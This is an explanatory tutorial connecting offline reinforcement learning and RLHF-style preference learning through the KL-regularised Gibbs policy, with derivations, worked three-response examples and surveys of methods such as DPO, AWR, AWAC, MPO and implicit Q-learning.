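# Offline reinforcement learning and preference learning: their shared solution and what each teaches the other

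## What are offline reinforcement learning and preference learning?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions to collect reward. Most of its algorithms learn by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm must work out a good rule for acting using only a fixed record of past decisions and the rewards that followed. Medicine and driving are standard examples, because trying out half-learned behaviour on patients or in traffic is dangerous.

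Preference learning, as language model developers use the term, means fine-tuning a model on human comparisons. People read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training then makes responses like the preferred ones more likely. ChatGPT made the technique famous. Offline reinforcement learning and preference learning have different histories and vocabularies, but both usually maximise expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy.

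### The basic terms

At each step of a reinforcement learning problem, the learner observes a state s, takes an action a and receives a numerical reward r, and then the state changes. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates these terms with a thermostat that aims for 70°F. The state is the room temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Turning the heater on in a cold room brings no reward until the room warms up, so the goal is to maximize total reward over an episode. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 can make later rewards count for less.

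Three quantities describe how good a situation or a choice is under a given policy:

- The value V(s) is the total future reward to expect from state s when the policy makes every choice.
- The Q-value Q(s, a) is the total to expect when the first action is a and the policy makes every choice after that.
- The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is how much better action a is than the policy's average action in s.

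Suppose the Q-value at 65°F is 8 for turning the heater on and 5 for leaving it off, and the policy turns it on with probability 0.8. The value of the state is then 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.4. The advantage of turning the heater on is 8 − 7.4 = 0.6, and the advantage of leaving it off is 5 − 7.4 = −2.4. Advantages always average to zero when weighted by the policy's probabilities.

Q-values also obey a recursion in which Q(s, a) equals the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. An algorithm can therefore learn from single recorded steps by moving its estimate of Q(s, a) towards the observed reward plus γ times its current estimate of the next state's value. This is called bootstrapping.

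*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the field's standard tutorial, sorts methods by where their data come from. In on-policy learning, each update uses data that the current policy has just collected. In off-policy learning, updates can also use data from older or different policies, but the learner normally keeps collecting more. In offline learning, a behaviour policy, which may be unknown, collected the dataset once, and the learned policy does not act in the environment until training is over. Older papers call this "batch reinforcement learning".

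People who work on language models use "on-policy" more loosely. Lambert notes that they apply it to responses from the checkpoint at which preference training started. Strictly, those responses are off-policy after the model's first update.

### Why fixed data are hard to learn from

A dataset with no examples of good behaviour may not show what good behaviour is. A less obvious problem arises even when good actions are well represented. For example, a clinic might have one type of patient and three treatments, with a reward of 1 for a recovery and 0 otherwise.

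| Treatment | True recovery rate | Patients in the records | Recoveries | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 500 | 345 | 69% |
| B | 60% | 400 | 244 | 61% |
| C | 40% | 4 | 3 | 75% |

A learner that picks the treatment with the highest estimated recovery rate will choose C, the worst one, even though the records contain ample evidence that A works well. This can easily happen by chance, since at least three of four patients will recover about 18% of the time when the true recovery rate is 40%.

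An online learner could make the same mistake, but it would then give C to the next hundred patients, see about forty recover, and lower its estimate to roughly 41%. An offline learner can't try C again, so its estimate stays at 75%.

Maximising makes matters worse because it favours overrated treatments and leaves underrated ones unused. If all three treatments have a true recovery rate of 50% and each is tried on four patients, the highest observed recovery rate will average about 70%, purely by chance.

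Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, use a three-action example like this to illustrate that, in general, the guarantee for a learner that relies on its point estimates depends on the least accurate estimate among all the actions. One remedy is pessimism, which lowers each estimate according to its uncertainty.

When there are many states, a neural network has to estimate values for actions that don't appear in the data. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, calls the result overestimated extrapolation, meaning unrealistically high values for actions that the data barely cover. According to *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the error can be arbitrarily large for actions far enough from the data.

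Bootstrapping then spreads these overestimates to other states. Q-learning, a common method, uses the highest Q-value in the next state as part of its target, and it considers every action, including those not recorded in the data. One inflated Q-value therefore raises the estimates for all the states that lead to that state.

This problem is called distribution shift. An algorithm fits its estimates on one distribution of states and actions and then relies on them under another. Some shift is unavoidable, since a policy has to act differently from the recorded behaviour to improve on it. Levine and colleagues give an example based on work by Ross and co-authors in 2011. Suppose the dataset labels the optimal action in every state, and a policy trained to copy those labels errs with probability ε on states like those in the data. Over H steps, the best possible bound on the number of mistakes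 grows as H²ε, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where the policy makes more. If the learner can collect labels in the states that its own policy visits, the bound improves to Hε. With ε = 0.01 and H = 100, the first bound is about 100 mistakes, which allows a mistake at every step, and the second is about one.

The simplest countermeasure Levine and colleagues describe is to limit how far the learned policy may differ from the behaviour policy. Preference learning uses a very similar limit.

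### Learning from comparisons

Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this ability to replace hand-written reward functions with learned preference models, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarizes it. In an influential 2017 paper, Christiano and co-authors had people compare short clips of Atari play. Researchers began applying the approach to language models in 2019.

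The classic procedure goes as follows:

1. Developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on example answers. This supervised model can follow instructions, and it usually becomes the reference policy, π_ref.
2. They sample two or more responses to each of many prompts, from this model or from others.
3. Human labellers mark which response in a pair is better. Today another language model often does this job.
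4. The developers train a reward model on the labels. It is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for prompt x and response y.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts probability towards those with high scores.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and its relatives skip the separate reward model and train the policy on the labelled pairs themselves.

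To turn choices into numbers, step 4 needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference of their rewards:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

When two responses have equal rewards, the probability that the labeller chooses either one is 0.5. If one response's reward is higher by 1, the probability that it is chosen is 0.73. A gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed labels as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labeller's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the model's reward for the chosen response is 1 higher than for the other response, and 1.31 if it is 1 lower.

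The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change its result. Comparisons can therefore show that one response to a prompt is better than another, but not whether both are good or how a response to one prompt ranks against a response to a different prompt.

The classic procedure is partly online, because the policy generates new responses throughout step 5. It is also partly offline, because in the basic version nobody labels those responses and the reward model isn't updated after training on the original comparisons. A strange response that the reward model overrates is therefore in the same position as treatment C. The policy can learn to produce it more and more often, and no new label lowers its score. True quality can then fall while the learned reward keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimisation.

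### The penalty and the objective

To keep the policy from running off in this way, developers charge it for departing from π_ref. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y) / Q(y)).

It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping P and Q changes the result. The measure weights each outcome by its probability under P, so outcomes that are very unlikely under P hardly count.

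When π is the policy being trained and π_ref is the reference policy, KL(π || π_ref) is the reverse KL and KL(π_ref || π) is the forward KL. Suppose the reference policy gives three responses the probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. A policy that nearly drops the second response, with probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, has a reverse KL of 0.62 and a forward KL of 1.57. A policy that promotes the rare third response, with probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50, has a reverse KL of 1.61 and a forward KL of 0.64. The reverse KL therefore penalizes adopting responses that the reference rarely gives more than dropping responses that it often gives, while the forward KL does the opposite.

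The two KL divergences also need different data. The reverse KL is an average over responses from π, so estimating it directly requires sampling from the policy being trained and comparing the log-probabilities that π and π_ref give each sample. The forward KL is an average over responses from the other distribution. These can come from a fixed dataset, so the policy only has to assign probabilities to existing text. Lambert points out that ordinary supervised fine-tuning minimises a forward KL in which the distribution behind the training examples replaces π_ref.

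RLHF penalises the reverse KL. Its objective is to find the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π || π_ref),

where the prompts x come from a dataset, the responses y come from π, and the KL term is an average over the same prompts. The temperature β sets the price of departure, and a large β keeps the policy close to the reference.

In the example above, suppose the rare third response has a reward of 1 and the other two have a reward of 0. The reference policy has an expected reward of 0.01 and no penalty. The policy that promotes the third response has an expected reward of 0.50 and a penalty of 1.61β. With β = 0.1, its net score is 0.34, which is higher than the reference policy's 0.01. With β = 1, its net score is −1.11, so the reference policy is better. The Gibbs policy is the exact maximizer of the net score over all possible policies.

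### One action or many

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. There are two ways to describe this process in terms of states and actions.

One way is to treat the whole response as a single action. The prompt is the state, and the episode ends after one reward. In reinforcement learning, a problem with a single step is called a bandit problem. Most preference learning papers describe the problem this way, and it matches the labels, which apply to complete responses. The drawback is that the set of actions is enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens.

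The other is to treat each token as an action. The state is then the prompt plus everything written so far, and the next state is the same text with one more token added. Transitions are therefore deterministic and known exactly, unlike a robot's, which depend on the physics of its surroundings. The reward model's score usually comes only after the last token, with γ set to 1 so that early tokens count as much as late ones.

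Both descriptions refer to the same model and the same objective. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the log-ratio log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), from which the KL penalty comes, also splits into a sum over tokens. In the token view, a half-written answer also has a value, and the next token has an advantage. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind much early RLHF, trains a second network to estimate these values, so it can credit tokens individually. Simpler algorithms give every token in a response the same credit.

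The single-action view is no longer exact when the model has to respond to something outside itself. In a multi-turn conversation, the user's next message changes the state in a way the model influences but does not control.

### How the two problems line up

With the single-action view in hand, the terms of the two fields correspond closely.

| | Offline reinforcement learning | Preference learning |
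|---|---|---|
| Situation | Logged state | Prompt |
| Choice | Logged action | Labelled response |
| Source of the choices | Behaviour policy | The model or models that generated the responses |
| Feedback | Recorded reward | A choice between two responses |
| What the learner estimates | Q-values or advantages | Reward, up to a constant per prompt |
| What the penalty pulls towards | Usually the behaviour policy | The reference policy, usually the supervised model |

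The two fields differ in a way that the last row doesn't show. In offline reinforcement learning, the behaviour policy produced the data, so a penalty for moving away from that policy also keeps the learner where the data support its estimates. In preference learning, a penalty for moving away from the reference policy does this only if the labelled responses came from that policy.

Often they did not. Lambert reports that the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, took their preferred responses from Qwen 3 32B and their rejected responses from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. The behaviour policy there is a pair of outside models. A penalty that pulls the policy towards the supervised model keeps it near its starting point, which may or may not be near the compared responses.

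## What policy maximises reward minus a KL penalty?

The maximiser is the Gibbs policy. It takes the reference policy's probability for each response and multiplies it by an exponential of the reward:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

The sum runs over every possible response y to the prompt x. Dividing by this sum, the normaliser, makes the probabilities add to one. If one response's reward is higher than another's by β, the formula multiplies its probability relative to the other by e, about 2.72.

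### Deriving the solution

The objective treats each prompt separately, so the derivation needs only one prompt, and the formulas below leave out x. The score of a policy π is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

Both sums are averages over π, so they merge into one. Writing r(y) as β log exp(r(y)/β) and moving it inside the logarithm gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

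This is nearly a KL divergence, except that the terms π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) add to Z instead of one. By the definition of π*, each of these terms equals Z π*(y). The factor Z contributes the same log Z to every term of the sum, and since the probabilities π(y) add to one, it comes out as a constant:

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π || π*).

The policy now appears only in the KL term, which is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise. So π* is the only maximiser, and its score is β log Z, the soft value.

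*Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) uses this rearrangement for general reinforcement learning, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) goes through it line by line for language models. Calculus would find π* too, but the rearrangement also shows that any other policy π falls short of the best possible score by exactly β KL(π || π*). A neural network may be unable to represent π* exactly, in which case maximising the objective finds the policy with the smallest reverse KL to π* among those the network can represent.

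### An example with three responses

Suppose the prompt is a request for help, and the model has three possible replies. The reference policy answers "No" with probability 0.5, "Yes, later" with probability 0.3 and "Yes, now" with probability 0.2. The rewards are 0, 1 and 2, respectively.

At β = 1, the exponentials of the rewards are 1, 2.718 and 7.389. Multiplying these by the reference probabilities gives 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478, which add up to Z = 2.793. Dividing each product by Z gives the Gibbs policy, (0.179, 0.292, 0.529). The table shows the results for other temperatures.

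| β | "No" | "Yes, later" | "Yes, now" | Expected reward | KL from the reference | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.465 | 0.308 | 0.227 | 0.76 | 0.003 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.35 | 0.32 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 | 1.76 | 0.92 | 1.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 2.00 | 1.61 | 1.84 |

As β grows, the Gibbs policy approaches the reference policy, and the soft value approaches the reference policy's expected reward of 0.7. As β shrinks towards zero, the probability moves to the response with the highest reward, and the soft value approaches that response's reward of 2. If several responses tie for the highest reward, they share the probability in proportion to their reference probabilities. A response that the reference policy never gives has zero probability for every β, whatever its reward.

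A response gains probability only if its reward exceeds the soft value, β log Z, because π*(y)/π_ref(y) equals exp((r(y) − β log Z)/β). At β = 1 the soft value is 1.03, so "Yes, later" loses a little probability, even though its reward of 1 is above the reference policy's average of 0.7. At β = 10 the soft value is 0.73, so "Yes, later" gains probability.

At β = 1, the reference policy scores 0.70, which is 0.33 below the best score. Its KL from π* is also 0.33, which matches the loss formula. A policy that always gives the best response, "Yes, now", earns the full reward of 2, but its KL penalty is log 5 = 1.61, so it scores 0.39, which is worse than leaving the reference policy untrained.

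### From a policy back to a reward

Taking logarithms of the formula and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. The second is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels in any comparison between two responses.

In the example at β = 1, the log-ratio is log(0.529/0.2) = 0.973 for "Yes, now" and log(0.179/0.5) = −1.027 for "No". They differ by 2, the original gap in reward. The log-ratio for "Yes, later" is −0.027, so each of the three implicit rewards is the original reward minus the soft value of 1.027.

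The policy does not determine the constant. Adding 5 to all three rewards multiplies every exponential and Z by e⁵, so the policy stays the same. Rafailov and colleagues therefore treat two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. They prove that if the reference policy gives every response a positive probability, each such class contains exactly one reward function that is β times a log-ratio. This is the one with Z = 1. Preference probabilities in the Bradley–Terry model don't depend on the constant either, so ideal comparison data contain everything about the reward that the KL-regularised problem needs.

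The calculation also requires the right β and the right reference policy. Someone who assumed β = 0.5 in the example would recover a gap of 1 instead of 2, because only the ratio r/β affects the policy.

Every policy with positive probabilities is optimal for some reward. For example, a policy that gives each of the three replies a probability of one third has implicit rewards of −0.41, 0.11 and 0.51 at β = 1, and it is the optimum for those rewards. An implicit reward therefore describes the current policy, and it matches the reward used in training only if training reached the optimum.

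### Why Z is out of reach for text

Z is quick to calculate when there are only three possible responses. For text, calculating it exactly would require a reward for every possible response to each prompt.

Z is also the average of exp(r/β) over responses from the reference policy, but estimating it by sampling can fail because the exponential can make the average depend on responses that samples almost never contain. Suppose β = 0.1, nearly all responses have a reward of 0, and one response in a million has a reward of 2. The common responses contribute about 1 to Z, and the rare ones contribute e²⁰/1,000,000, or about 485. A thousand samples will miss the rare responses 99.9% of the time and give an estimate of 1, when the true value is about 486. The Gibbs policy would give those rare responses 99.8% of its probability.

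Rafailov and colleagues say that estimating the normaliser Z takes a lot of computation, even with a trained reward model. Robot control has the same difficulty, since Z is then an integral over continuous actions instead of a sum. *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Srinivasan and Knottenbelt, 2025) avoids estimating Z by comparing two actions in the same state, because Z cancels from the ratio of their probabilities. DPO uses the same cancellation for pairs of responses, while advantage-weighted regression (AWR), an offline method, uses exponential weights on recorded actions.

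Another way around the problem starts from the loss formula. The reference policy pays no penalty, so its score is its expected reward, and the formula gives

β log Z = (expected reward of π_ref) + β KL(π_ref || π*).

In the example this is 0.70 + 0.33 = 1.03. The right-hand side contains the unknown π*, which *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) replaces with the policy being trained. The replacement becomes exact if that policy reaches π*. The resulting expression needs only ordinary averages over samples, with no exponentials of rewards, but for whole responses one sample per prompt is too few to estimate those averages.

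### Extending the solution to many steps

When a policy makes a series of choices, each choice affects later rewards and penalties. The objective becomes the expected sum of r − β KL over all steps, discounted by γ, where each step's KL is between π and π_ref in the current state.

At the last step, only the immediate reward is at stake, so the single-step solution applies. The best achievable score from that state is its soft value. One step earlier, an action brings its immediate reward plus the discounted soft value of the state it leads to. This total is the soft Q-value, and it takes the place of the reward in the formula. Repeating the argument gives the soft Bellman equations:

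Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V*(s′)]

V*(s) = β log Σ π_ref(a|s) exp(Q*(s, a)/β)

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((Q*(s, a) − V*(s))/β)

Here s′ is the next state, and the sum runs over actions. In the ordinary Bellman equation for an optimal policy, V*(s) is the largest Q-value. The soft value lies between the reference policy's average Q-value and the largest one. Richemond and Maginnis (2017) note in *A short variational proof of equivalence between policy gradients and soft Q learning* that the soft value becomes the largest Q-value as the temperature goes to zero. They also show that, for γ below 1, the equations have a single solution, which repeated updating will find. Text generation usually has γ = 1, but responses have a maximum length, so a calculation can start at the end and work backwards.

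The three replies can illustrate this if each word is a token. The reference policy starts with "No" or "Yes", each with probability 0.5. After "Yes", it continues with "later" with probability 0.6 and "now" with probability 0.4. At β = 1 and γ = 1, the calculation runs as follows:

1. After "Yes", the soft value is log(0.6e¹ + 0.4e²) = 1.523.
2. At the start, the soft Q-value is 0 for "No" and 1.523 for "Yes", so the soft value is log(0.5e⁰ + 0.5e^1.523) = 1.027. This is the same soft value as before.
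3. The optimal policy says "Yes" with probability 0.821 and then "now" with probability 0.644. The product is 0.529, the same probability that the single-action calculation gave.

The agreement depends on using soft values. The reference policy's ordinary value after "Yes" is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4, and using 1.4 instead of 1.523 lowers the final probability of "Yes, now" to 0.517. This happens because 1.4 is the expected reward when the reference policy chooses the second word, but the improved policy will choose it. Zhang points out that reweighting each token by the reference policy's ordinary advantage does not generally produce the Gibbs policy over whole responses.

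The last soft Bellman equation also lets us interpret the log-ratio for single tokens. Schulman and colleagues rearrange it to show that β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) equals Q*(s, a) − V*(s), a soft advantage. Ordinary advantages average to zero under the policy, but soft advantages average to β times the KL divergence in that state, because V* includes the penalty for the current choice and Q* does not.

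The loss formula holds for random transitions as well as for text. Liu (2026) proves in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* that any policy falls short of the optimum by β times the KL between its distribution over whole paths and the optimal policy's, with discounting treated as a chance of stopping after each step. However, randomness changes how well the reference policy's data cover the optimum.

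### Where the formula came from

The single-step result is older than reinforcement learning. Richemond and Maginnis identify it with the Gibbs variational principle of thermodynamics and with the Donsker–Varadhan formula from the mathematics of rare events. Later researchers derived it in several ways, using different reference policies.

*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) presents a method for inferring the goals behind observed behaviour. Many policies usually match a set of demonstrations on average, so the method chooses the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most random. This policy chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its soft Q-value. The policy's values follow a soft Bellman recursion, which is ordinary value iteration with a log-sum-exp in place of the maximum.

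Their formulation implicitly uses a uniform reference policy. For n actions, the KL from the uniform policy is log n minus the entropy, so penalising that KL and rewarding entropy differ only by a constant if every state has the same number of actions. The maximum-entropy approach was also an early use of the formula in reverse, to infer reward from behaviour. In one test, Ziebart and colleagues learned costs from five imperfect demonstrations of hovering a simulated helicopter, and the controller they derived from those costs often did better than the demonstrations. A rival method that looked for a cost function under which the demonstrations were optimal did poorly, because no such function existed. *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, 2010) also applied the approach to route choices in over 100,000 miles of taxi driving.

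*Relative Entropy Policy Search* (Peters, Mülling and Altün, 2010) addresses learning from limited data, where a policy that simply maximises estimated return can discard useful experience and settle too early on actions that looked good by chance. The method, REPS, sets a firm limit ε on the KL between the states and actions that the new policy would produce and those in the data. The solution reweights the observed distribution exponentially, so the data take the place of the reference policy. The user chooses ε, and the optimisation determines the temperature. In the three-reply example, a KL limit of 0.32 would give the policy in the β = 1 row of the table, and a limit of 0.92 would give the one in the β = 0.5 row.

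REPS can learn from data that an unknown policy collected, as offline reinforcement learning requires, though most of its experiments collected new samples after each update. Its results depended heavily on the initial policy. In simulated robot table tennis, learning that started from a policy with a success rate of about 24% could stall at about 39%, while better initial policies led to rates of up to 59%.

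Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied the formula to sequence models in *Sequence Tutor*. They trained a recurrent neural network on melodies and then fine-tuned a copy with rewards for following rules of music theory. They used the original network as the reference policy, whereas earlier work on KL control, the branch of control theory they drew on, had used a uniform policy or the policy from the previous iteration. Their objective is the same as RLHF's apart from scaling, with each note as an action and the notes so far as the state. Listeners rated the fine-tuned network's melodies as significantly more pleasant than the original's. They also applied the method to generating molecules, where it increased the share that were valid.

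Jaques and colleagues also tried a simpler approach that adds log π_ref(a|s) to the reward and runs ordinary Q-learning. This leaves out the −log π term of the KL penalty, so the optimal policy is deterministic. In the three-reply example at β = 1, the adjusted rewards would be −0.69, −0.20 and 0.39, and the optimal policy would always answer "Yes, now", whereas the optimal policy under the full KL penalty gives all three replies some probability.

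### The Bayesian reading

The Gibbs formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and then normalises. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood and the optimal policy as the posterior.

Their clearest case is a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, the Gibbs policy is then the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Other rewards with an upper limit can be treated the same way after subtracting a constant that brings their maximum to 0 or below, because their exponentials can then serve as probabilities. Subtracting 2 from the rewards in the three-reply example gives −2, −1 and 0, whose exponentials are 0.135, 0.368 and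 1. If someone samples replies from the reference policy and keeps each with the corresponding probability, about 38% remain. These follow the Gibbs policy exactly, and 53% of them are "Yes, now".

Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights to move it toward the same distribution. This is variational inference, which looks for the closest available approximation to a posterior. For β = 1 and these shifted rewards, the objective J(π) is a lower bound on the logarithm of the survival rate, and the gap is KL(π || π*). *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the equivalence to whole trajectories of AI agents and notes that the proof is mathematically the same as the one used for variational inference.

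Korbak and colleagues argue that this explains why the penalty belongs in the objective. Without it, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly, and so loses the variety of the original model. They also separate choosing a target distribution from approximating it. For example, a developer who wants a model that never swears can define the target as the reference distribution with all swearing removed, and then either fine-tune towards it or filter samples. Failures can come from a badly chosen target or a poor approximation.

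They go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Their evidence is that maximising reward without a KL term degrades the text, while a method that minimises a forward KL to the target performs about as well as RLHF, even though it is not equivalent to reinforcement learning. The equivalence alone can't settle this, because it supports both descriptions equally.

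The temperature is harder to interpret. Under the Bradley–Terry model, exp(r(y₁) − r(y₂)) is the odds that a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂. At β = 1, the Gibbs policy multiplies the reference policy's odds between two responses by the labeller's odds, as Bayes' rule would if the labeller's odds were the likelihood ratio. At β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, it first raises the labeller's odds to the tenth power. A reward gap of 2 means the labeller prefers y₁ with 88% probability, but the policy multiplies the reference odds by about 485 million. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the general pattern that a strong penalty means a modest update from the pretrained model. But Bayes' rule gives no reason to count one judgement ten times, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on settings of this kind.

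Bai and co-authors found in 2022 that expected reward during RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL from the starting model. The Gibbs formula gives this relation when rewards under the reference policy follow a normal distribution. If their standard deviation is σ, the Gibbs policy gains σ²/β in expected reward at a KL of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ√(2 KL). This only partly explains the finding, because the formula compares optimal policies at different temperatures, while Bai and co-authors measured policies that were still in training.

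## How do offline RL methods train towards that policy?

In offline reinforcement learning, the reference policy is usually the behaviour policy μ that produced the dataset. The Gibbs policy in each state is then

π*(a|s) = μ(a|s) exp(A(s, a)/β) / Z(s).

The advantage A can replace the Q-value because the two differ only by V(s), which is the same for every action in a state. An algorithm can rarely apply the formula directly, since μ is often unknown and robot actions are continuous. Several methods instead train a neural network π to imitate the logged actions, giving better actions more weight.

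### From the Gibbs policy to weighted imitation

Training minimises KL(π* || π), which splits into two sums:

KL(π* || π) = Σ π*(a|s) log π*(a|s) − Σ π*(a|s) log π(a|s).

Only the second sum depends on the network. Substituting the formula for π* turns it into an average over the behaviour policy:

Σ π*(a|s) log π(a|s) = E[exp(A(s, a)/β) log π(a|s)] / Z(s), with a drawn from μ.

The logged actions are already samples from μ, so if we ignore Z(s) for now, training maximises the average of exp(A(s, a)/β) log π(a|s) over the dataset. This is ordinary supervised learning with a weight on each example.

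We can check this with the three-reply example. Suppose the dataset contains 1,000 replies from the reference policy: 500 of "No", 300 of "Yes, later" and 200 of "Yes, now", with rewards 0, 1 and 2. The average reward is 0.7, so the advantages are −0.7, 0.3 and 1.3. At β = 1, the weights are 0.50, 1.35 and 3.67, and the weighted counts are 248, 405 and 734. Dividing these counts by their total gives probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529, the same as the Gibbs policy.

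This step doesn't require sampling actions from the new policy or modelling μ. Minimising the opposite divergence, KL(π || π*), would require both, as Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020) explain in *AWAC*.

Both directions of the KL divergence have the same optimum if the network can represent π*. Otherwise, KL(π* || π) penalises the network for leaving out actions that π* favours. If good drivers steer left or right around an obstacle and the network can only represent a single bell curve, the best fit under this objective is centred on the obstacle.

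### What dropping the normaliser does

Most methods leave out the factor 1/Z(s). This multiplies the weight of every action in a state by Z(s), so the actions' relative weights stay the same, but states with a larger Z(s) have more influence on training. When A is the behaviour policy's advantage, Z(s) is 1 if all actions are equally good and larger if they differ, so states where the choice of action matters get more weight. A network flexible enough to fit every state would learn the same policy either way.

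Nair and colleagues tested the omission on three tasks with a simulated robot hand, estimating Z(s) from ten sampled actions per state. After offline training and further online practice, the success rates were as follows:

| Task | With estimated Z(s) | Without Z(s) |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen | 84% | 98% |
| Opening a door | 0% | 95% |
| Moving an object | 0% | 54% |

They suggest that errors in the estimates outweighed the benefit of the correction. They also point out that the states in the dataset already differ from those the new policy will visit, so preserving their exact proportions has limited value.

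Leaving out the baseline V(s) is riskier. An older method, reward-weighted regression, does this by using exp(return/β) as the weight. At β = 1, an action in a state with value 10 counts about 22,000 times as much as an equally good action in a state with value 0.

### AWR, AWAC and MPO

Weighted imitation requires an estimate of the advantage, and the result depends on whose advantage it is.

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR; Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) uses the behaviour policy's advantage. It fits V(s) to the returns recorded after each state, then subtracts V(s) from the return that followed each action. To reduce noise, it replaces part of the recorded return with a value estimate. It keeps β fixed, and it caps the weights because occasional huge ones made training unstable.

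AWR can also run online, adding new experience to its dataset after each update. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, it scored 9,136, against 9,297 for soft actor-critic, a leading method, and 1,400 for reward-weighted regression. On the harder Humanoid task, it scored 4,996, against 8,048 for soft actor-critic. Removing the baseline made performance noticeably worse. Trained on fixed datasets of a million steps, AWR matched or beat the policies that had produced the data.

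With a fixed dataset, however, AWR improves on the behaviour policy only once. Its advantages are calculated as if the policy takes one action and then returns to the old behaviour. Suppose some logged robots walk from A to B, and a few others walk from B to a reward at C. If most robots at B turn back, the behaviour policy's value at B is low, so AWR gives little weight to actions that lead there. A better policy would combine the two paths to get from A to C, which researchers call stitching.

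Advantage-weighted actor-critic (AWAC) uses the current policy's advantage. It trains a critic, a network that estimates Q-values, by bootstrapping from the critic's own value for an action the current policy would take next. The critic's values change as the policy improves, so good behaviour later in a path can raise the value of earlier steps. But the critic has to evaluate actions that may not be in the data, and AWAC relies on the weighted imitation step to keep those actions close to the logged ones.

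Nair and colleagues designed AWAC for offline training followed by online practice. For the robot-hand tasks, they provided 25 human demonstrations and 500 attempts by a policy trained to copy them. AWAC then learned to turn a pen within 120,000 steps of online practice, equivalent to about 20 minutes. Most of the other methods failed to learn the door and object tasks in the time allowed.

Maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO) also uses the current policy's Q-values, but it makes the current policy the reference as well. Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, alternate between two steps:

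1. They sample several actions per state from the current policy and weight each by exp(Q/η), where a chosen KL limit determines the temperature η, as in REPS.
2. They fit the network to the weighted actions by maximum likelihood, with a second KL limit on how far it may move.

Because MPO changes its reference each round, its policy can keep moving further from the starting policy. If the Q-values stayed fixed, k rounds at temperature η would give the same policy as one round at η/k. This matters offline because, although MPO can learn its Q-values from old data, neither of these two steps keeps its policy close to that data.

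### Implicit Q-learning

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) allows stitching without evaluating any unlogged action. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, replace the maximum over actions with a statistic called an expectile. They fit V by minimising

E[ |τ − 1(u < 0)| u² ], with u = Q(s, a) − V(s),

over logged states and actions. The indicator 1(u < 0) equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. Errors therefore have weight τ when the action is better than V(s) and weight 1 − τ when it is worse. At τ = 0.5 the loss is an ordinary squared error and V is the average. A higher τ pulls V towards the best logged actions.

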